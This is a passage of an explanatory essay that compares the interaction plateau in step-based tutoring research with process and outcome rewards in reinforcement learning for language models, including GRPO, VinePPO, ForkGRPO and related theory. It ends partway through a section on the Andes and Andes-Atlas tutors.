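# What step-based tutoring shows about how finely to supervise AI

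## Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

In step-based tutoring, a tutor, usually a computer program, responds to each step of a student's solution instead of waiting for the final answer. Research groups have worked on such programs since the late 1960s, and their experiments bear on how much reasoning a student should do between one piece of feedback and the next. That amount of reasoning is the grain of the feedback, and a finer grain means the student does less reasoning before getting feedback.

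AI developers face a similar choice. When a language model solves a mathematics problem by writing out its reasoning and then an answer, its developers can score the answer alone or score the steps as well. Scoring the steps tells them more about each attempt but costs more. Tutoring research is a natural place to look for guidance, partly because its main result is unexpected. Learning gains rise as feedback moves from answers to steps, then level off as feedback becomes finer still. Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist who builds and studies tutoring systems, calls this pattern the interaction plateau.

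### One problem at three grains

A single line of a student's work can depend on several inferences. VanLehn illustrates this in *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* with a problem that asks how far a Porsche travels if it starts from rest, accelerates at a constant rate in a straight line and reaches 10 metres per second after 3 seconds. A good student might write only d = (v/2) × t, where v is the final velocity and t is the time, and get 15 metres. That equation depends on three inferences. The car starts from rest, so its initial velocity is zero. Its acceleration is constant, so its average velocity is halfway between its initial and final velocities, or 5 metres per second. It travels in a straight line, so the distance is its average velocity multiplied by the time.

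Now suppose a student forgets the averaging, writes d = v × t and gets 30 metres.

An answer-based tutor receives only the student's final answer, 30. The student works on paper, types in the number and learns that it is wrong, and may get a hint and another try. The homework site WebAssign works this way, according to *Interaction plateau*, an entry in the wiki of the research centre LearnLab. The mistake could be in the physics, the algebra or the arithmetic, so the student has to check all three.

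With a step-based tutor, the student types the equation itself. Andes, a physics tutor that VanLehn helped to develop, colours each entry green or red as soon as the student makes it, and gives a hint on request. It turns d = v × t red before the student has calculated anything. The student then knows which line is wrong, but must still work out which of the three inferences behind it went wrong.

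A substep-based tutor asks about the reasoning behind a line of the student's work. At a symposium at MIT, VanLehn (2012) gave the example of a tutor that does this after a student enters an equation. For the Porsche problem, it might ask what the car's average velocity was. Such questions can reveal problems that a red mark would not. In a sample dialogue from VanLehn (2008), *What does the Interaction Plateau imply for Lifelong Learning Companions?*, the tutor asks for an object's velocity when it hits the ground, and the student suggests zero. The tutor replies that it meant just before the impact. The student may simply have been thinking of a different moment.

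VanLehn, in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, equated grain with the number of inferences between interactions, which allows a rough count. For the Porsche problem, the count is three inferences plus some algebra and arithmetic for answer-based tutoring, three plus a little algebra for step-based tutoring, and about one for substep-based tutoring. The count also depends on the student. Someone who first enters the average velocity as a separate equation gets finer feedback from the same software.

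It also depends on the designers, because inferences, unlike steps, aren't visible on the screen. VanLehn gives the example of a student who goes from 2.3x = 42.45 to x = 18.46. Designers who want to catch rounding errors have to treat the division and the rounding as separate inferences, while those who think students should find their own rounding errors can treat the whole move as one.

A red mark does not always mean bad reasoning, either. For *What Do Students Do When Using a Step-Based Tutoring System?*, Ranganathan, VanLehn and Van de Sande (2014) recorded ten physics students talking aloud as they used Andes. One problem asked for the work a man does when he pushes a crate 5 metres with a force of 24 newtons. A student typed the correct equation, W = F*d, but Andes turned it red because the student had not defined the variables. After three failed attempts to define the force, the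 student deleted the equation. An answer-based tutor would have checked only for 120 joules. A tutor that checks steps enforces its designers' idea of a proper step, which can include many requirements besides sound reasoning.

### The outer loop and the inner loop

VanLehn describes the behaviour of any tutoring system as one or two loops. The outer loop runs once per task, mainly to pick the next problem. It may offer a menu, follow a fixed sequence, keep the student in a unit until they have mastered it, or match problems to an estimate of what the student knows. The inner loop runs once per step. The system may give a hint, the student takes the step, and the system responds. An answer-based tutor has no inner loop. It sets a problem, collects an answer, comments on it, and then moves on or allows another try.

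A tutoring system can judge steps without interrupting after each one. SQL-Tutor, which teaches students to write database queries, gives no feedback until the student clicks a submit button, then analyses everything entered so far. Sherlock, which trains people to find faults in avionics equipment, interrupts a problem only when an action would seriously damage the equipment or injure the trainee, and leaves other feedback for a review at the end. Designers can therefore choose what feedback covers separately from when it arrives. Both choices matter in AI training, where scores for individual steps commonly arrive after the whole attempt.

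### Measuring what a student has learned

A student who finishes every problem with a tutor's help may have learned little, so experimenters test students without that help afterward. In *Plateau study*, Hausmann, van de Sande and VanLehn gave physics students the same problems to solve with a cut-down Andes that checked only final answers, the full Andes, or a human tutor at a whiteboard. Everyone took a pre-test, studied a short text for 15 minutes, worked on the problems for 45 minutes and took a post-test alone. The post-test repeated 13 multiple-choice questions and added new quantitative problems based on the same principles. On the multiple-choice questions, the experimenters calculated each student's gain as a share of the possible improvement, so a student who rose from 40% to 70% had a gain of one half.

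Different experiments use different tests, and researchers put them on a common scale with the effect size, d:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of tutored group} - \text{average of comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) reviewed 50 controlled evaluations and found a median effect size (d) of 0.66, enough to raise a student from the 50th percentile to the 75th. On an exam with a standard deviation of 10 points, the tutored students would average 66.6 if the other students averaged 60.

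An effect size means little unless the reader knows the comparison group and the test. Marginal Revolution's *How good are computers as tutors?* (2013) quotes the abstract of VanLehn's 2011 review of tutoring experiments, in which "no tutoring" means instruction that covers the same content without a tutor. The test matters at least as much. In the 2016 review, the size of the improvement depended heavily on whether evaluators used locally developed or standardized tests.

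### How a language model learns from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to what to write or do next. Developers give it a problem and sample several complete attempts, called rollouts, which a verifier scores. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make rollouts like the high-scoring ones more likely and rollouts like the low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats. The textbook account in Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same process, with a verifier or reward function scoring the model's reasoning.

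The verifier can be a simple program. For mathematics, it may compare the final answer with a reference, and for code, it may run a set of unit tests. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes deterministic checkers of this kind as reliable and hard for the policy to manipulate. The verifier can also be another language model. In one experiment in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, during its training on mathematics problems.

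A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout with others on the same problem. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) gives the intuition: training encourages attempts that beat the group's average and suppresses those that fall below it. For a rollout with reward r, the size and direction of the push, called the advantage, is

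$$A = \frac{r - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Suppose a policy tries the Porsche problem four times and gets the correct answer, 15 metres, once. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the others has about −0.58. If all four had failed, every reward would have equalled the average and the policy would have learned nothing from the group.

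The reward in this example is an outcome reward, which *F-GRPO* (2026) defines as one that depends only on final correctness. Because it applies to the whole rollout, it reinforces every line of the successful attempt equally, including any that were irrelevant or wrong, and it penalizes a sound first line in a failed attempt as much as the mistake after it. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame is the credit assignment problem.

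A process reward scores individual steps. If a rollout correctly sets the initial velocity to zero and then wrongly takes the average velocity to be 10 metres per second, a process reward can credit the first step and withhold credit from the second. Few tasks come with a program that can do this, so developers train a process reward model to judge whether each step is sound.

The step scores these models learn can mean different things. Human annotators can mark a step as correct or incorrect, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a step's score as the probability that the solution up to that point will lead to a correct final answer. These measures can disagree, because a policy may write a false step and later correct it, leaving that step with a fair chance of leading to a correct answer, and a true step may not help reach the answer. Developers can estimate the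 probability by sampling many continuations from the same point, but this takes a lot of computation and the estimate can diverge from whether the step is actually correct, as Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Human labels avoid that mismatch but are hard to collect in quantity. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, note that solutions in two standard test sets average 7.1 and 13.4 steps, each of which needs its own label.

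### Choosing a solution and training a policy

Developers use step judgements for two quite different jobs, and it is easy to run the evidence for them together.

One use is to choose among finished solutions. The policy writes perhaps a hundred answers to a problem, the process reward model scores the steps in each, and the developer keeps the answer with the best score. According to the survey by Zheng and colleagues, this re-ranking was the main early use of process reward models. The policy does not change, so an experiment of this kind shows only that the process reward model can distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

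The other job is to train the policy, with the step scores as rewards. An early example in the survey is Math-Shepherd, a 2023 system whose automatic verifier scored each step of a mathematical solution. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that a data-analysis model was more accurate after training with process rewards than with outcome rewards alone. Training is the closer parallel to tutoring, since the learner itself changes. Scoring errors also do more harm in training. If a process reward model overrates some kind of step during re-ranking, the developer may pick a poor answer, but in training the policy learns to produce more such steps.

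### Matching the two settings

| Tutoring | Training a model | Shared role |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Policy | The learner |
| Tutor | Verifier | Judges the learner's work |
| Hint | Reward | What the learner gets back |
| Unaided post-test | Held-out benchmark | Tests performance on problems outside the training |

The third row is the weakest match, because a reward is only a number, while a hint can include an instruction to define a variable or a reminder of a principle. The closest thing to a reward in Andes is the red or green colouring, but a student can respond to the colouring by fixing her equation immediately, whereas the reward in the training loop above affects only later attempts. The amount of practice also differs. Ranganathan's students completed an average of 5.9 problems in a two-hour session, while each training batch in the Qwen3-8B experiment held 1,024 rollouts (64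 groups of 16 attempts). Feedback that is too sparse to help a student in one session might be adequate for a learner that makes so many attempts.

VanLehn has also applied tutoring research to machines. In *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, written for an MIT Press volume on interactive task learning, the study of how robots and software agents can learn new tasks from people, he reviewed what a person teaching a "bot" is likely to do. He expected such teachers to be good at noticing errors but much worse at diagnosing them, so the bot might have to invent its own test cases and work out the repair. He also thought the comparison with human tutoring might fail in places. Human tutors usually work from homework that a school has set, but bots have no school. Tutors also often soften criticism into a pause or a leading question to spare a student's feelings, and a bot may not recognise that as criticism.

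His subject was a person who explains a task to a machine, watches it try and corrects it. Training a policy on thousands of scored rollouts is less like classroom teaching, and results about students may not hold there. Experiments can test the analogy. If the interaction plateau carries over, process rewards should train better policies than outcome rewards, and rewards for units smaller than a step should add little.

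## How feedback on steps locates an error

Researchers had good reason to expect that finer feedback would keep helping. VanLehn summarizes about 20 studies of why human tutors are effective and finds strong evidence for only two explanations: their feedback catches errors quickly, and their hints push the student's reasoning along. Computer tutors also give feedback and hints, but human tutors might still do better because of what he describes as the interaction granularity hypothesis, which holds that tutoring becomes more effective as its grain becomes finer. Experiments contradicted the hypothesis for grains finer than a step, but its mechanism still plausibly explains why feedback on steps works better than feedback on answers. AI developers have encountered the same mechanism in training.

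### Searching for the mistake

Suppose a problem takes eight inferences and a student gets each one right with probability 0.9, independently. The chance of a right answer is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so a student who is good at every part of the problem will still get it wrong more often than not. Learning that the answer is wrong barely helps to find the cause, since it raises the chance that any particular inference was wrong from 10% to only 18%.

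Finer feedback leaves fewer inferences to check for an error. If the tutor responds after every two inferences, a red mark means at least one of them is wrong, and each has a 53% chance of being wrong. If the tutor responds after every inference, a red mark shows which one is wrong.

The savings shrink quickly as feedback gets finer, though. Suppose the student has made one mistake and rechecks the inferences in random order until they find it. That takes 4.5 checks on average in a chain of eight inferences, 1.5 in a chain of two, and 1 when the feedback covers a single inference. Moving from feedback on answers to feedback on two-inference steps therefore saves three checks, and moving from there to single inferences saves half a check. This assumes that the student recognizes the mistake when they see it again. A student with a misconception may recheck a wrong inference and approve it,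 in which case a tutor who points at that inference helps much more.

Hints also work better when the student needs only a few inferences to reach the next step. In VanLehn's account, a hint prompts a few inferences, which in answer-based tutoring may be too few to reach the answer. In his example dialogue, 40% of the apples in a basket have worms and 25% are rotten inside, independently. The student has to find the chance that an apple has a worm but no rot, and is stuck. The human tutor asks whether the event breaks down into two simpler ones, and the student sees that it does. The tutor then asks for this in symbols, and the student writes P(worm & rot). The tutor says to check the "rot", the student corrects it, and the tutor moves on to the rule for multiplying probabilities.

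With only the first of those hints, the student would still have had to write the symbols, recall the rule, work out that 75% of the apples have no rot, and multiply to get 0.3. Leaving the "no" out of the symbols would have produced 0.1 instead, and the student would have had no sign that this omission caused the wrong answer.

### One reward for many steps

Outcome rewards create the same problem in AI training on a larger scale, because they give every part of an attempt the same credit. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, a typical solution to a grade-school math problem is about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, while a solution to a hard competition problem is 10,000 to more than 30,000. When a model works as an agent, calling tools and reading the results, an attempt can take 100 turns or more. If the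 attempt fails, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

For example, a policy that solves a problem 60% of the time might write a ten-step solution with an error in step 7. The chance of success stays at 0.6 through the first six steps. It falls to 0.1 at step 7 because the policy rarely recovers from this error, then stays there, and the final answer is wrong. With rewards of 1 and 0 as before, the GRPO formula gives this attempt an advantage of (0 − 0.6)/0.49, or about −1.22. The alternative is to score each step by how much it changed the chance of success.

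| Part of the solution | Chance of success afterwards | Advantage from the outcome | Change in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 6 | 0.6 | −1.22 each | 0 |
| Step 7 | 0.1 | −1.22 | −0.5 |
| Steps 8 to 10 | 0.1 | −1.22 each | 0 |
| Final answer | 0 | −1.22 | −0.1 |

The outcome penalizes all ten steps, while the comparison of values penalizes only step 7. (The value of a point in a solution is the chance of success from there, and the last 0.1 disappears when the policy commits to a wrong answer.)

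Outcome rewards can still teach the policy to avoid the error, given enough attempts. The first six steps get an advantage of about +0.82 in the 60% of attempts that succeed and −1.22 in the 40% that fail, which averages to zero. Attempts containing the bad step 7 succeed only 10% of the time, so that step's average advantage is about −1.02. The policy needs many attempts to learn this difference because each attempt also gives the first six steps credit or blame they don't deserve, and this has to average out.

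### Estimating the value of a step

Developers have to estimate the chance of success at each point. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, does this with a second neural network, the value network, which learns to predict the result from a partial attempt. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works for mathematical reasoning. They gave the value network five possible next steps and checked whether it ranked the best one highest, having identified the best by sampling 256 continuations from each. For most of the training, the network did little better than chance.

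Their replacement, VinePPO, takes advantage of a convenient property of text. A developer can return to any point in a solution by feeding the model everything it had written up to there. VinePPO does this at each step, samples K new continuations from the current policy, and uses the share that succeed as the estimated value:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

The estimated value of a partial solution s is the average of R_k over K continuations from s, where R_k is 1 if continuation k reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. The default is K = 9. The advantage of a step is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it, and every token in the step gets that advantage. In the ten-step example, if five of nine continuations succeed from the end of step 6 and one of nine from the end of step 7, step 7 gets an advantage of 1/9 − 5/9, or about −0.44.

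When Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated these changes on a sample of competition problems, most steps made little or no difference to the chance of success, which makes a uniform penalty look especially wasteful. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than both PPO and GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems, with models of 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The extra sampling made each round of training up to five times slower than PPO's for the smaller model and up to twice as slow for the larger one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two-thirds for the larger.

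In these experiments, VinePPO worked out the credit for each step entirely from final answers, with no person or model judging the steps. So developers can make credit finer without collecting finer labels, but they need to be able to return the model to an earlier step. Zhang warns that feeding a model its earlier text does not restore the state of an outside environment. If an agent has already sent an email or changed a database, for example, the text alone can't return it to its earlier position.

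### How often outcomes misassign credit

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FORKGRPO*, used similar sampling to measure how often an attempt's final outcome is misleading about a part of it. They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that generates text by filling in masked positions, on grade-school mathematics, and made it write from left to right during training. For each problem, their method samples eight attempts and picks one as a reference. It then chooses three points along the reference, usually at the start of a sentence or line where the model's predictions are uncertain, and samples eight continuations from each. Comparing the continuations' average reward at successive points shows whether the segment between them helped.

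Over the first ten training updates, between 8% and 38% of the segments in failed attempts had raised the estimated chance of success, but an outcome reward would have discouraged them. The opposite mistake was rarer, as between 1% and 5% of the segments in successful attempts had lowered that chance. Jia, Zhou and colleagues also looked at attempts with an advantage of about zero, which happens when every attempt in a group gets the same reward. Between 3% and 17% of these attempts contained at least one segment that had changed the estimated value, so they held useful training information that the outcome reward had missed.

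These figures probably include some false alarms. They count any change in the estimates, however small, and with only eight continuations from each point, a segment that has no effect can appear to help or hurt by chance. The same experimenters checked how often smaller samples agreed with 32 continuations about the direction of a change. They agreed 74% of the time with two continuations, 92% with eight, and 95% with 16. These rates are somewhat inflated because the smaller samples were drawn from the same 32. Still, the asymmetry makes sense, because a single uncorrected error can ruin a long solution, so failed attempts should contain plenty of good work.

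### When changes are too small to see

Luck in sampling also explains why the benefits of finer credit can run out. If the true chance of success from some point is p, the standard error of an estimate from K continuations is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

For p = 0.5 and K = 9, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.17. A step's advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is usually larger. When step 7 cuts the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1, the standard error of the difference is about 0.19. The drop of 0.5 is more than two and a half times that, so it will usually be visible.

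Suppose the same damage comes from five steps in a row, each of which lowers the chance of success by 0.1. With nine continuations before each step and nine after it, the standard error in most of these comparisons is more than twice the drop. At the first step, the estimated chance of success would rise about a quarter of the time. Detecting that first drop as clearly as the drop of 0.5 would take more than 300 continuations from each point.

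Each refinement takes more sampling than the last. If a developer divides one harmful step into five smaller ones and the harm is spread evenly, there are five times as many points to evaluate, and each needs roughly 25 times as many continuations to show the harm as clearly. A sampling error also distorts the estimates for adjacent steps, so an unusually lucky sample after step 3 makes step 3 look better than it was and step 4 look worse.

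ForkGRPO deals with the noise by shrinking small changes more than large ones. It multiplies each estimated change, Δ, by

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2 + u}$$

where u reflects the sampling error and falls as the number of continuations rises. If rewards are 0 or 1 and there are eight continuations at each point, u is 0.0625 for all but the last segment. A measured drop of 0.5 then becomes 0.4, but a drop of 0.1 becomes about 0.014. Five drops of 0.1 would together receive a penalty of only 0.07, although they do as much damage as the single large one. This protects the policy from false alarms at the price of nearly ignoring errors that build up gradually.

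Noise in one attempt matters less when training includes thousands of attempts, because VinePPO's estimates are unbiased for any K and their errors tend to cancel. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that even small values of K worked well, though accuracy still improved as they raised K from 1 to 3 and then to 9. With a fixed budget, however, more points mean fewer continuations from each, and ForkGRPO did slightly better with three branching points than with seven. All of this applies to values estimated by sampling, whereas a verifier that can identify a false step directly doesn't need continuations.

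### What outcomes can reveal in principle

Separate step rewards may be unnecessary if outcomes already contain information about steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, with suitable data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

The setting is a fixed collection of attempts, each with a total reward equal to the sum of unknown rewards for its steps. The learner looks for step rewards whose sums best match the totals. Many totals with overlapping steps can narrow down the individual rewards much further than one total can. For example, if bread and milk cost 5, bread and eggs cost 6, and milk and eggs cost 7, then bread must cost 2, milk 3 and eggs 4. The learner can then attach the inferred step rewards to other attempts and run any algorithm designed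 for process rewards.

The difficulty is that errors can hide in a sum. An inferred reward might be too high for an early step and too low for a later one, and the total would still match. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie show that this can't happen systematically at points that many attempts pass through. If different routes to the same point carried different errors, the steps after that point would have to cancel all of them, and those steps don't depend on the route. The theorem bounds the error in the predicted performance of a policy, up to a constant, by

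$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts, |𝓡| is the number of reward functions under consideration (one of which must be correct), and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes a step from a given point and how often the data contains that step from that point.

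Polynomial growth can still be large. If the number of steps doubles and coverage stays the same, the learner needs eight times as many attempts to keep the same guarantee. This is an upper limit, so the real requirement may be lower, but a factor of eight would matter to a developer who pays for every attempt.

Coverage is the more serious assumption. A task might involve ten choices between two options, with different routes leading back to the same points. If the choices in the data were made by coin flips and the policy always picks the better option, each good step is twice as common under the policy as in the data, so C is 2. The whole sequence of ten good steps is 1,024 times as common. The theorem is an advance because it depends on the first ratio rather than the second.

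With language models, the two ratios can become the same. If a point in a solution is defined as the exact text so far, two solutions that differ by one early word can never reach the same point afterwards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge this for models that work token by token. The usual guarantees for process rewards depend on the same coverage, so the comparison between the two kinds of reward still holds, but the guarantees for both may be weak.

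One way around this is to treat differently worded solutions with the same meaning as being at the same point. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) models reasoning this way and finds a different obstacle, which is that good and bad early steps can lead to similar later positions. The final outcome therefore carries less information about a step the more steps follow it. If each later step preserves 85% of the signal, about 20% remains after ten steps and less than 1% after thirty. Beyond some distance from the end, the number of attempts needed to judge a step grows exponentially. The paper argues that the equivalence between outcome and process rewards fails here because the coverage ratio also grows exponentially with length.

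Even in that model, the learner doesn't need feedback on every step. Emadi's example is a semiconductor line with 50 stages and 10,000 test wafers. If each stage preserves 85% of the signal, final tests can assess only about the last 47 stages, so the manufacturer needs at least one intermediate inspection. At 90%, the limit is 72 stages and final tests are enough. How quickly the signal fades in a real language model has to be measured. The evidence from VinePPO doesn't fit well with Emadi's explanation that value networks fail because information about early steps is weak. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the network's errors grew towards the end of a solution, and suspected that it had memorized common openings.

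Outcomes also provide little information about steps when the two are only loosely connected. Fan and colleagues analysed models that learn to judge whole solutions from outcome labels alone. They showed that accurate judgements must reflect whether the steps are correct if the outcome depends closely on the steps and is hard to predict in other ways. The second condition would fail if, for instance, long solutions were usually wrong, because a model could then do well by checking the length.

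The theorem also does not cover a learner that chooses its own attempts, as a policy does in the training loop described earlier. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for this case that can learn efficiently from outcomes if a single dataset could cover everything the candidate policies might do. The paper also constructs a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards as the number of features in the reward grows.

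An algorithm that needs few attempts can still need a lot of computation. The general algorithm from Chen and colleagues has to solve an optimization problem that they describe as computationally inefficient, although a simpler version works when each action has a predictable result. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie offer some practical guidance on what to reward. They prove that rewarding each step by its advantage, the *change* in expected success, preserves the best policy, while rewarding it by expected success itself can make a worse policy score highest. VinePPO rewards the change, whereas Math-Shepherd, the earlier system for scoring mathematical steps automatically, rewarded expected success.

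Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that any advantage of process rewards in experiments probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms rather than a lack of information in outcomes. VinePPO's results fit that view, since it improved on PPO without any step labels. But VinePPO also generated extra continuations, which gave it outcomes that PPO didn't have, so the comparison can't show how much a better algorithm would gain from the same data.

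## What tutoring experiments found as feedback became finer

Like the comparison of VinePPO with PPO, tutoring experiments often change more than one thing. A tutor who discusses every inference usually explains more and takes longer than one who only marks answers, so students may learn more because of the extra explanation or time rather than the finer feedback. The most useful experiments keep the content the same and change only the interaction, but there are few of them. Most compare step-based tutoring with something finer, and hardly any compare it with answer-based tutoring.

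### Averages and direct comparisons

VanLehn's 2011 review tested the interaction granularity hypothesis against published experiments. The hypothesis predicts that human tutors do best, because students often reason aloud (VanLehn, 2008, *The Interaction Plateau*) and the tutor can step in at almost every inference. The psychologist Benjamin Bloom had also claimed in 1984 that human tutors raised students' scores by two standard deviations.

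The review covered all ten possible pairings of no tutoring, human tutoring and the three kinds of computer tutoring. In VanLehn's results below, a positive effect size means the first kind of tutoring in each pair did better, and "reliable" means statistically significant.

| Comparison | Number of effects | Mean effect size (d) | Share reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based over no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 | 40% |
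| Step-based over no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 | 68% |
| Substep-based over no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Human over no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 | 80% |
| Step-based over answer-based | 2 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Substep-based over answer-based | 6 | 0.32 | 33% |
| Human over answer-based | 1 | −0.04 | 0% |
| Substep-based over step-based | 11 | 0.16 | 0% |
| Human over step-based | 10 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Human over substep-based | 5 | −0.12 | 0% |

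Compared with no tutoring, the average effect of tutoring more than doubles when feedback moves from answers to steps, but finer feedback doesn't increase it further. Human tutors are barely more effective than step-based programs, and their average effect is far below the two standard deviations Bloom reported. VanLehn thinks Bloom's result had more to do with standards than with tutoring. Bloom's tutors kept students on a unit until they scored 90%, and ordinary classes that required only 80% still gained one standard deviation.

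The four averages against no tutoring come from different experiments, with different subjects, students and tests. If the step-based programs' tests happened to match their lessons more closely, those programs would look more effective than they were. A direct comparison avoids this because both groups take the same test and, in a good one, study the same content. Step-based tutoring is 0.36 ahead of substep-based tutoring in the averages but 0.16 behind in the eleven direct comparisons.

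There is least direct evidence for the move from answer-based to step-based tutoring, where learning gains are supposed to rise before they level off. Only two effects compare step-based with answer-based tutoring, and only one of them is reliable. Their mean of 0.40 is close to the 0.45 that the averages suggest. However, substep-based tutoring beat answer-based tutoring by 0.32 and step-based tutoring by 0.16, which implies that step-based tutoring is only 0.16 better than answer-based tutoring. In the single comparison of human tutors with answer-based tutoring, the human tutors did very slightly worse. Feedback on steps probably teaches more than feedback on answers, but it is unclear from these figures how much more.

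There is more evidence for the flat part, but the lack of reliable differences is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose substep-based tutoring is better by 0.16 standard deviations and each experiment has 20 students per group. One experiment would find a reliable difference about 8% of the time, and eleven independent experiments would all miss it about 40% of the time. Detecting a difference that small 80% of the time would take about 600 students per group. So the eleven comparisons are good evidence against a large benefit from finer feedback but poor evidence against a small one.

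### Dialogue against the same explanation as text

The most thorough experiments on the flat part came from the Why2 project. In *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?*, VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2007) describe seven of them, all on physics questions that need an explanation instead of a calculation. In one question, a light car and a massive truck collide head-on, and students have to explain which vehicle feels the greater force and which one's motion changes more. The forces are equal, so the lighter car's motion changes more, but many students believe the heavier vehicle exerts the greater force.

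In the first experiment, 98 students who were taking or had recently taken college physics worked on ten such questions. Each student typed a short essay, got help with it, and then saw a model answer. Only the help differed:

- Some students had a typed conversation with a human physics instructor.
- Some talked with Why2-Atlas, a program that usually picked a flaw in the essay and asked a series of questions about it. If a student doubted that the car exerts a force on the truck, it asked whether the car could dent the truck.
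- Some talked with Why2-AutoTutor, another program, which used hints and prompts to draw out the missing points.
- The rest read a set of short lessons and then revised their essays.

The experimenters took unusual care to match the content across groups. They wrote the lessons by turning Why2-Atlas's questions and answers into statements. For example, a question about the direction of gravity on a pumpkin became a statement that gravity acts downwards. They couldn't script the human tutors, but they compared the wording statistically. The human tutors' content was about as similar to the other groups' content as the two programs' content was to each other.

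After adjustment for pre-test scores, the average score on the multiple-choice test was 77% for students with human tutors, 78% for those using Why2-Atlas, 76% for those using Why2-AutoTutor and 79% for those who read the lessons. No difference was reliable. The students who read the lessons took about an hour, compared with two hours for students with human tutors and three for students using either program.

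With around 20 students per group, the standard error of each comparison was about 0.3 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. VanLehn and colleagues calculated that it had at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect, but they assumed the effect would be a full standard deviation. Their third experiment tested students more thoroughly, with questions about less familiar situations and a second round of tests a week later. Students who used Why2-AutoTutor scored higher than readers on 14 of 17 measures, although no single difference was reliable. The measures are not independent, because they all came from the same 62 students, but the results hint at a small benefit from dialogue.

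The choice of comparison group mattered much more. In the second experiment, students who used Why2-AutoTutor outscored students who read ordinary textbook passages by 1.02 standard deviations, and the textbook readers did no better on the multiple-choice test than students who studied nothing. The textbook readers wrote no essays, and their passages explained principles in general terms instead of applying them to problems like those on the test. An experimenter who had run only this comparison might have credited the dialogue with an effect that came largely from the choice of text.

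### When the material was too hard

In the fourth experiment, human tutoring was clearly better than reading. VanLehn and colleagues reused the questions and lessons from the first experiment but recruited students who had never taken college physics and had them study a ten-page introduction first. On the multiple-choice test, students who typed to a tutor beat the readers by 0.80 standard deviations, and those who spoke to one beat them by 1.64. Eight of the 42 students who started with a tutor dropped out, while every reader finished, but the dropouts had the same average pre-test score as those who stayed.

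Finer feedback may not be the only reason for this result. The lessons assumed some knowledge, such as that horizontal and vertical motion can be analysed separately, and a human tutor could explain this to a student who didn't know it. When a tutor did so, the student received extra content as well as finer feedback. VanLehn and colleagues suggest two other explanations: students may skim a text that frustrates them but find it harder to ignore a tutor, and they may learn more from trying to produce a step and being corrected than from reading it.

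Most of the advantage disappeared with easier material. In the fifth experiment, which used half as many questions, novices in all four groups learned about the same amount overall, though human tutors still helped those who started with the lowest scores. For the last two experiments, the team rewrote all the material for novices, taught the prerequisites first, and left out the human tutors because it could no longer match their content to that of the other groups. Students who used the two programs did no better than readers on the multiple-choice or essay tests. The one reliable exception was a fill-in-the-blanks test, on which Why2-Atlas students beat the readers. Students who wrote no essays and only read the questions, lessons and model answers also did about as well as everyone else.

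In later talks, VanLehn classifies the lessons as step-based tutoring, in which the tutor shows an explanation when a step is missing or wrong. But the 2007 software never analysed those students' essays. They all read the same lessons, and the software didn't tell them which of their steps were wrong. The Why2 experiments therefore test whether a dialogue teaches more than the same explanation as text, not whether feedback inside a step adds anything to feedback on the step. Their result is also a little awkward for the claim that learning rises as feedback becomes finer, up to the level of steps. If students learn as much with no feedback on their steps, it is hard to say what that feedback contributes.

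The two programs also handled dialogue poorly. In one sample dialogue, a student says that two forces have the same magnitudes but opposite directions. Why2-Atlas recognizes only "same", and then asks about the directions. A program that interpreted students' answers better might have taught them more. The human tutors did understand the answers, yet in the first experiment their students did only about as well as students given the lessons. But the human tutors were also at a disadvantage, because students waited an average of 24 seconds for each typed reply. In the fourth experiment, students with a spoken tutor did better than those with a typed one by 0.65 standard deviations.

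### Dialogue after feedback on each step

Comparing the physics tutor Andes with another version of it, Andes-Atlas, gave a cleaner test because both judged every step. When Andes detected a conceptual error, it showed the student about 300 words of explanation. Andes-Atlas covered the same content with questions. For example, where the explanation stated that acceleration is the change in velocity over time, Andes-Atlas asked what acceleration is a change in and waited for the student to answer "velocity".

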